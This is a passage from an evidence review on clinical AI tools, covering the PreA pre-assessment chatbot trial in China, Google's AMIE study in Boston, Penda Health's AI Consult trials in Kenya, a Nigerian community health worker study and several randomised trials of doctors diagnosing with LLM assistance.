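Unlike the Boston study, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group. It tested a chatbot called PreA, short for pre-assessment, at two large teaching hospitals in Guilin and Gansu. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with almost no information and has only a few minutes. PreA was meant to do the missing first consultation.

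PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. It takes a patient's history, then offers one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and suggests tests, according to *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026), a commentary on the trial. The specialist gets all this in a referral report just before the patient comes in.

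The trial randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The analysis covers 2,069 of them and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. In the group without PreA, the specialist's report gave only the patient's age and sex.

| Outcome | Without PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the specialist consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.99 |
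| Physician's attentiveness, rated by patients from 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by specialists from 1 to 5 | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results, so patients could evidently manage the chatbot on their own.

The shorter consultation is the most reliable finding because it comes from the hospitals' records and the chatbot's own logs. Specialists still saved about a minute per patient, even though they spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report and only four seconds on the bare one. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which made the whole process more than two minutes longer for them. Basu describes the gain as partly a shift of work from doctors to patients. That may not bother people who would have been in a waiting room anyway, and waits at these hospitals averaged over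 half an hour.

Tao and colleagues also found that participating specialists saw 28.5 patients per shift, against 24.8 for non-participating doctors matched on specialty, shift and rank. This part of the study was not randomised, and doctors who sign up for such a trial may work faster than those who don't.

The ratings are weaker evidence because patients knew whether they had used a chatbot, and specialists could tell a full report from a line giving the patient's age and sex. Basu objects in particular to the headline claim that care coordination improved by 113%. The score rose by about two points on a five-point scale, and almost any structured report would have beaten the one the control group got. More surprisingly, patients found their doctors more attentive even though consultations were over a minute shorter. Perhaps doctors who already know a patient's history ask better questions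 and look at the screen less, or perhaps patients who had just used something new were inclined to rate the whole visit more favorably.

A shorter consultation is not necessarily better. Four and a half minutes is already very little time for a new patient with an unexplained symptom. Cutting it to three could be harmless if the lost time would have gone to routine questions, but it could be dangerous if the patient would have used that time to mention something else.

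### Did the diagnoses improve?

The Chinese trial provides surprisingly little evidence on this question for its size. Nobody compared the specialists' diagnoses with a reference standard or, as Basu notes, measured adverse events, repeat visits or the time to the right diagnosis.

After the trial, Tao and colleagues compared a sample of PreA's reports with the notes that specialists wrote afterwards. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Outright disagreement was rare, ranging from 2.8% to 5.7% across history, diagnosis and tests. In most of the other cases, the specialist had recorded nothing to compare. When the specialist had recorded a diagnosis, PreA's matched it more than 90% of the time.

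The specialist had read PreA's report before making the diagnosis, so their agreement is flawed evidence of accuracy, as it was in the unconfirmed Boston cases. "Agreement" was also defined broadly, including cases where the specialist's diagnosis was among the alternatives PreA had accepted.

In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether specialists were copying the chatbot. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on patients who had not. It did little better than chance. There was also no significant difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that specialists were not just adopting what the chatbot wrote.

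The null result could equally be read as a disappointment. If the notes look the same with and without PreA, there is no sign that it changed anyone's diagnosis, for better or worse. Yet 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The suggestions may mostly have confirmed what the specialists would have thought anyway. They may also have mattered in a few cases, too few for a classifier to detect in notes that were short and often missing. Missed diagnoses could easily be among those few cases, so the null result is only weak evidence that PreA has no effect on them.

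The same doubt applies to the Boston study. In 25 of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript, the clinician said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study had no comparison group of clinicians, and the Chinese results show that doctors can feel helped even when their decisions don't measurably change.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues trained the same model further on recordings of local primary care consultations, then compared the two versions on simulated patients. The retrained version learned the shortcuts of hurried doctors. Basu reports that it failed to offer a diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. The hospitals used the other version, which patients, doctors, nurses and managers had helped to design. Since this was a simulation with a small model, the percentages may not apply to other systems. But a hospital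 that plans to improve its chatbot by training it on its own consultations should probably check the quality of those consultations first.

### From gathering facts to checking them

Brodeur and colleagues interviewed the ten Boston clinicians who saw the most study patients. The clinicians said they normally spend the first part of a visit finding out what is wrong, but when a patient had already told the AI, AMIE, they could begin by confirming the account and then discuss what to do next. These patients came in with an orderly story and clear questions, whereas patients who had searched online brought scraps of information that didn't fit together or didn't apply to them. The clinicians compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student. The supervisors, who had watched AMIE live, rated it higher, at the level of a resident.

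Clinicians rated the chat as helpful preparation in 33 of 44 surveys and as somewhat unhelpful in four. Some complaints were about timing. The transcript came by email outside clinicians' normal preparation hours, so they reviewed the same patient twice. Integration with the medical record would presumably fix this.

Google announced the *Lancet* paper under a stronger heading, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), and emphasized what the chat does for the visit. The evidence for this comes from interviews and surveys of people who had all been through the same process. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had given a more accurate account seven months earlier, when they wrote that the study had no controlled comparison and so could not support quantitative claims about how well the approach works compared with ordinary care.

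Starting a visit from a written history has its own risks. A doctor who takes the history personally chooses each question in light of the last answer and notices when the patient hesitates, while a doctor who checks a summary starts from facts that AMIE selected. The patient can spot and correct an error in the summary, but the summary doesn't show which questions AMIE failed to ask. If nobody has asked the bus driver whether his father had a heart attack at 50, the summary will look complete without that information.

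Blinded internists checked the Boston transcripts for such gaps and found few. They rated the family history as inadequate in four cases, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one. In 43 cases they considered it acceptable that AMIE had left out the family history, as it surely is for a sore throat. The supervisors warned that clinicians might anchor on AMIE's diagnoses and rely on it too much. Neither the Boston study nor the Chinese trial measured how often a clinician caught an omission or was misled by one. Basu argues that future trials should count such events from the start instead of inferring from similar notes that they didn't happen.

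Some evidence suggests that an AI can give doctors a fuller patient history. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI intake tools, mentions a small study in which a system called Spine-GPT led to more complete recorded histories. The study was not randomised, and a more complete history helps only if the doctor has time to read it.

Patients liked AMIE but did not entirely trust it. They found it polite, felt at ease and thought it explained things well, and most would use it again. Their attitudes toward AI, measured by a standard questionnaire, improved after the chat and were still better after they had seen the clinician. But they filled in the second questionnaire after the supervising doctor had joined to correct errors and settle their worries, so the improvement may be partly due to the doctor.

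Fewer than half of the patients believed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or found it honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues note that these ratings were consistently worse than those given by actors in simulations. A patient who doubts that the chat is private may leave out their drinking or an affair and get a worse diagnosis as a result. Simulations would not reveal this problem because actors have no secrets at stake. The internists who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns more highly than the patients did.

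### Who could not take part

The Boston participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent visits, while 51% of the participants were under 50. The supervisors noticed that older patients needed longer chats, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more illnesses and medicines to describe. Their symptoms also have the most possible explanations, and the study provides the least evidence about them.

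Some of the barriers came from the safety arrangements rather than the AI. Brodeur and colleagues required a laptop or desktop because the supervisor had to see the patient's screen, so the bus driver could not have joined if he only had a phone. Even with a suitable computer, about 7% of the people who enrolled could not finish because of trouble with their devices. The language requirement also prevented the study from checking a worrying simulation result, that an earlier version of AMIE diagnosed less accurately when patients had low English literacy.

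PreA reached a much wider range of people than the Boston study, which shows that AI interviews don't have to be limited to such a narrow group. Tao and colleagues designed it for patients who read poorly. Of the participants, 15% had no more than a primary school education, and more than a third had an income below 2,000 yuan a month. In about a fifth of cases, a relative or other carer took part on the patient's behalf, which is one way to include people who can't type. Consultations became shorter in every age, education and income group the researchers looked at.

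Basu worries that using AI to reach poorer patients could create a two-tier system, with hospitals that have few doctors handing more and more of the encounter to a chatbot while patients who can afford it keep a doctor's full attention. Neither trial shows this happening. But a tool whose best-proven effect is to shorten consultations will be most attractive to hospitals where consultations are already short, and those hospitals are also the least able to follow up patients and find out what they missed.

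### Virtual urgent care and the trials to come

AI interviews are easier to introduce where the whole visit is already online. In this setting, Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI's recommendations at intake with the physician's final recommendations in the same visit (*Comparison of initial artificial intelligence (AI) and final physician recommendations*). Their system combined hand-written rules with several machine-learning models trained to sort cases into known categories, and did not use an LLM. Brodeur and colleagues describe the result as promising and say the AI's diagnoses and plans could contribute meaningfully as an intake tool.

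In this retrospective study, the researchers reviewed past visits, which let them examine ordinary care without a supervisor on every call. This was not possible in Boston. The study did not compare care with and without AI, since all the visits were AI-assisted. The physician also made the final decision and had more information than the AI, so a difference between their recommendations doesn't by itself show which was right.

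*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a much larger analysis with the same difficulty, covering 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits, and its first suggestion in 60.9%. These figures are similar to AMIE's, and the large sample makes them very precise. Because the clinicians could see the AI's list while they decided, the review treats the figures as a measure of how often clinicians and the AI agreed, not of how often either was right.

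Google has its own randomised trial with Included Health, an American virtual care company. The trial should include the comparison group that the Boston study lacked, but Google does not appear to have published any results from it by early December 2026.

Such a trial needs to be large if it is to say anything about misdiagnosis. Suppose that 6.3% of primary care patients suffer a diagnostic error, as Newman-Toker estimates, and that an AI interview would cut this by a third, to 4.2%. For a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

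n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the AI, and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. This gives about 1,800 patients in each group, and researchers would have to follow all of them closely enough to establish the correct diagnoses. The Chinese trial had about 690 patients in each group, which would have been enough to detect a halving of the same baseline error rate if its researchers had checked the diagnoses.

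## Does an AI that checks clinicians' decisions reduce errors in working clinics?

An AI that checks clinicians' decisions reduces the errors that doctors find when they later read the clinic's notes, but nobody has yet shown that patients do better. Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 round-the-clock primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The AI there reads what the clinician writes during the visit and warns them when something looks wrong, but never talks to patients. Two large studies measured its effect, and one was a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks to see whether they recovered.

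### From the note to the traffic light

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the software displayed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. She says that without the warning she would have sent him home.

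The software is called AI Consult. The officer types into the electronic record as usual. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the record sends what she has written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes the relevant guidelines and gives examples of what should be rated green, yellow or red. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave everything as it was. If she changes the entry, the model checks it again.

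Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the timing of the check mattered a great deal. They first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. The team also needed several attempts to set the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs now trigger one, but the team relaxed its requirements for a complete history because the early version interrupted officers too often.

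Penda introduced an older version in February 2024 that worked only when the officer pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Officers tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious flaw in a safety check, because an officer who doesn't realize they are wrong has no reason to press the button. The automatic version runs without a button press, so officers no longer choose when to use it.

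### Fewer errors on paper

Between January and April 2025, Penda turned on the automatic version for a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits by 106 officers. The model ran silently for the officers without the tool, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded 5,666 of the visits. They knew nothing about the tool or the study. They read the record of each visit and scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

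| What the panel judged | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

If the reductions held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, about 22,000 fewer visits would include a diagnostic error.

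These error rates are much higher than the 6.3% that Newman-Toker gives for primary care, but the panel defined error much more broadly. A physician could mark a diagnosis down for being too vague, or for leaving out a second condition such as anemia. The panel also had only the written record, so an officer who examined a child carefully but wrote only two lines about it would probably score badly. By the end of the study, notes by officers with AI Consult were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for their colleagues. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking, where the two are hardest to tell apart.

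Two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on diagnosis was 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one, so it matters less here than a shared preference for thorough notes would. When Korom and colleagues used two OpenAI models as graders, the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20%, larger than with physician graders. The researchers suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly, because AI Consult had already been judging the same notes. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

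The colors helped predict diagnostic errors, which the panel found in 46% of visits where the last signal for the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. An officer who takes a green signal as proof that the diagnosis is right would still be wrong about one time in five, by the panel's standard.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Penda phoned them after eight days and reached fewer than 40%. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

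Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The model was running in the background and raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with low oxygen. That clinician had the tool, but the visit took place early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't display reliably. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable. They may be right, but about 40% of visits in the group without the tool ended with a red alert, so the presence of one in a visit that went badly is weak evidence that seeing it would have changed the outcome.

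### Getting officers to respond

In the first month, the tool made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one signal still red, whether or not the officer could see it. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance.

Penda sped up the software and then began a campaign in which each clinic got a "peer champion" who coached colleagues. Managers tracked how often each officer left a visit in red and showed officers their own rate and rank. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda trained them to write during the visit. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. All the reductions in the table come from this second period.

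The result is therefore due to the software and the campaign together. A clinic that only installs the software should probably expect results closer to those of the first month. Use can also decline over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in a hospital emergency department, reports that the system was integrated safely but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

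Ranking officers by how often they clear a red signal also gives them a reason to clear it in the quickest way, which may be to reword the note. However, one result suggests that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. The share of their visits in which the first signal in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, but hardly changed among officers without the tool. This result still relies on GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as a mistake.

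### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a stricter test of an almost identical tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomised 103 officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that it randomised groups, here each officer's patients. Randomising individual patients would not have worked, because officers would have applied what they had learned from the tool to patients they saw without it. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial with Gates Foundation money, and some of the researchers work at Penda. The trial added no incentives for officers to use the tool.

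The officers' 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the AI. Two family physicians from a panel of six then independently judged each reported event.

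The analysis included 9,347 patients, after excluding those who withdrew, were lost to follow-up or were treated by the wrong officer. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A value below 1 favors the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a difference. The same statistical model gives an estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

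### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be 1.08, slightly in favor of the officers working alone. The reversal probably comes from the mix of clinics, which differed between the two groups after randomizing officers. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The AI group's raw failure rate will be misleadingly high if more of its patients came from clinics where treatment fails more often regardless of who is on duty.

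Invented numbers for two clinics show how far this can go:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 failed (3%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 failed (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 failed (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 failed (1.75%) |

The AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where failure is common, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it comes closer to comparing patients in the same circumstances.

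The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is fragile because it rests on 196 failures and its direction depends on the adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the AI. This agreement is less convincing than it sounds, since a model of this kind pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. Michigan Public described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the adjusted odds, while the number of patients whose treatment failed was higher with the AI.

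### Better notes, much the same treatment

The panel also graded the records of 2,000 visits, and here the AI group did clearly better. The odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for a comprehensive note. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. If 70% of records had an appropriate diagnosis without the AI, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% had one with it, which is a much smaller increase than 74%.

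This evidence is the same kind as in the earlier study and has the same weakness. The software also let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading text that GPT-4o wrote.

The care officers gave patients changed much less. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics, wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons were too small to be informative. For malaria drugs, the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 3.43. Officers without the AI identified slightly more patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest this was because the AI helped the other officers recognise that some such patients already had the disease.

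Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the AI, while the model cost four cents per patient to run. The researchers added the spending analysis after the trial, and the four cents does not include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Patients don't seem to have noticed the tool. The 826 who answered a satisfaction survey gave a median score of 4 in both groups, and 95% said their consultation had been the right length. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and consultations in the AI group were at most slightly longer. In the earlier study, they were more than three minutes longer with the AI. The studies may have timed visits differently, or officers may have spent less time on the warnings after the coaching campaign ended.

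There were 27 hospitalizations and six deaths in the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the AI. Among the patients analyzed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. These numbers are reassuring but much too small to rule out rare harm.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (92% combined). It considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases (4%) and was neutral about the other 40. It judged the officers' response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases (72%).

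Officers ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, followed it partly in 573 and followed it fully in 195. The panel judged 716 of their responses unjustified. Even if those included every case in which an officer ignored the advice or followed it fully, the remaining 289 would have to be cases of partial compliance. The true number is probably a good deal higher, since the panel had little reason to fault officers for fully following safe advice. A large part of the lost benefit must therefore come from partial compliance, where an officer might order the missing test but keep the unnecessary antibiotic.

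Some of these officers may have had good reasons. The panel worked from the record, so it would not have known that a patient couldn't afford the test unless the officer had written it down. "Safe and appropriate" is also a fairly low standard for advice. A suggestion to repeat a blood pressure reading is nearly always safe, but an officer with a full waiting room may still skip it. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one officer complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything.

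Officers also disregarded helpful advice before the pop-ups were introduced. In a separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers used the button version, which also ran on GPT-4o. The officers changed nothing in 62% of the visits. In 362 visits, about a quarter, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the AI had given helpful advice. They were more willing to adopt the AI's occasional harmful suggestions. These officers had asked for a second opinion, so irritation at being interrupted can't be the whole explanation. Obong'o and colleagues interviewed staff about the same version and found that officers weighed the recommendations against their own knowledge and experience before deciding whether to follow them.

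GPT-4o is now an old model, and the trial's researchers expect newer ones to reason better. Penda chose it partly because slower reasoning models would have replied too late to be useful. But if 92% of the red alerts were already sound, a better model would remove only a small part of the problem. Whether officers act on sound alerts depends on training, workload and trust, and the campaign in the earlier study did more to get them to act than any change of model could have.

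### Why fewer errors might not reach the patient

One reason the trial could have missed a real benefit is that so few patients got worse. Agweyu and colleagues planned for treatment failures to halve, from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool that prevents perhaps one diagnostic error in six. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5%. By the usual formula, a trial would need around 13,000 patients in each group to detect that fall reliably, and half as many again because patients of the same officer tend to resemble one another, for a total of about 40,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a meaningful difference would require about 139,000. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it.

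Most people who visit a primary care clinic also get better whatever the officer prescribes. About 60% of the trial's patients had a feverish or infectious illness, and many such illnesses pass without treatment. An officer who prescribes a useless antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the patient still recovers in the usual time.

Other errors take longer than two weeks to do damage. Suppose Njeri had sent home the boy with the heart defect. His cold would probably have cleared up within a few days, and his mother would have told the research assistant on day 14 that he was well. The visit would have counted as a success in the trial. Similarly, a missed diagnosis of high blood pressure or diabetes may take years to harm the patient.

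Patients' behavior after a visit is also an imperfect guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicine sought help outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. People who came for an antibiotic and got one were presumably satisfied. A tool that helps officers avoid unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek help elsewhere, even as it improves their treatment.

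Finally, Penda was already better than most clinics of its kind. It audits its officers regularly, and an earlier set of computerised reminders, together with other improvements, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. All 16 clinics also had the button version of the AI in 2024, and some of the officers without AI in the trial may have used the automatic version a few weeks earlier. If they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged, the difference between the groups would be smaller. A clinic with less training and no audits might gain more, but would also find it harder to run the kind of campaign that made officers pay attention.

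### Did care improve, or only the notes?

All these explanations assume that the AI did improve care and that the trial could not detect the consequences. The AI may instead have mostly improved the notes. Neither Penda study can show which is true, because nobody re-examined the patients.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers' training concentrates on outreach and basic care. Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using either version of the plan. Later the physician compared the original and revised plans, in random order and without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests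 for malaria, urinary infection and anemia.

With the LLM's help, the health workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of the 660 patients and the prescription for 54%, and after 95% of visits they said that it had helped them give better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients judged that 43% of the original plans and 43% of the revised plans missed a diagnosis that needed treatment. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. The revised plans called for 15 more urine tests, which would have found one infection, and 27 more anemia tests, which would have found one case. They left out 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive.

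Abaluck and colleagues then asked university physicians to judge plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes, much as the panels at Penda had done. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the LLM's help reduced that error rate by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had seen the same patients in person found a drop of only four points, which could be due to chance.

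The reviewers may have been right. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the university physicians gave more credit for treating it. They had more training and may have better understood what untreated high blood pressure does over 20 years. The physicians on site may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets. The researchers picked the 59 cases because the first ratings were extreme, so the size of the gap can't be applied to ordinary patients. The health workers may also have taken less care over their revisions because they weren't treating anyone.

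Even so, the comparison weakens the case that Penda's better notes meant better care. Agweyu and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the tool improved both. Their evidence for better notes is strong, but officers prescribed much the same drugs and diagnosed high blood pressure no more often, which fits the Nigerian result fairly well.

The Nigerian study also offers a partial explanation. Just over half of the LLM's suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Poor notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's account of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient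 that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

Other randomised trials do little to fill the gap, because they test different uses of AI. Agweyu and colleagues compare their trial with two others, both of chatbots. In the Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues, the chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The other trial is *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared care assisted by Google's AMIE with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions, where the AI was meant to make up for a shortage of subspecialists.

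The next trial of a tool like AI Consult could use the Nigerian method and have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients in each group without seeing the first clinician's notes. A few hundred of these examinations would show whether officers with the AI miss fewer diagnoses, and would cost far less than enrolling 139,000 people.

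## Do doctors diagnose better when they can consult an AI?

In some randomised experiments, doctors who can consult an AI diagnose better than doctors who can't. In others they do no better, and they often score lower than the same AI working alone. These experiments randomly assign doctors to work through prepared cases with or without an AI's help, whereas the AI tools in Kenya and Nigeria commented on plans that clinicians had already written for real patients. Using prepared cases lets researchers score every diagnosis against a known answer, but the experiments don't measure whether patients recover.

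### The GPT-4 trial

The best-known experiment dates from late 2023 and used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use Google and their usual medical references, and a randomly selected half could also use ChatGPT.

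The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. For each one, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which doctors had used ChatGPT. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined.

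These scores measure reasoning rather than the share of cases diagnosed correctly. Doctors with ChatGPT had 1.9 times the odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. GPT-4's own lead over the doctors without ChatGPT is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points, because it rests on three runs through six cases. Some of that lead may also reflect thoroughness, since a model that writes out every finding for and against a diagnosis will earn marks that a doctor in a hurry misses.

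In October 2026, Sánchez still called this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?*, although several others had appeared by then.

### Mixed results since

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases about a year later, with a version of GPT-4 that had detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The AI analysed the case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and criticised each diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, while those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it.

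Two trials in rheumatology had very different results, although Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg worked on both. In the first, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 medical students were given three teaching cases. Half used ordinary resources, in practice Google and medical websites. The other half first answered using the same kinds of resources, then put the case to ChatGPT with a prompt the researchers had written. The students' top diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases with ChatGPT and 32.4% without it.

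The second trial, ALLIANCE, tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based tool that European regulators have certified for medical use. The participants were 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Doctors in the control group could use anything except an LLM, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Syfrah. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported that the first diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. Cases took an average of 94 seconds with the tool and 206 seconds without it. Doctors with the tool were 57% confident on average in diagnoses that were right a third of the time, and those without it were also overconfident.

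*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2026) reports 556 case evaluations by 97 participants, three quarters of them nephrologists (kidney specialists). Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could revise their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of evaluations, compared with 37.2% for participants without the AI.

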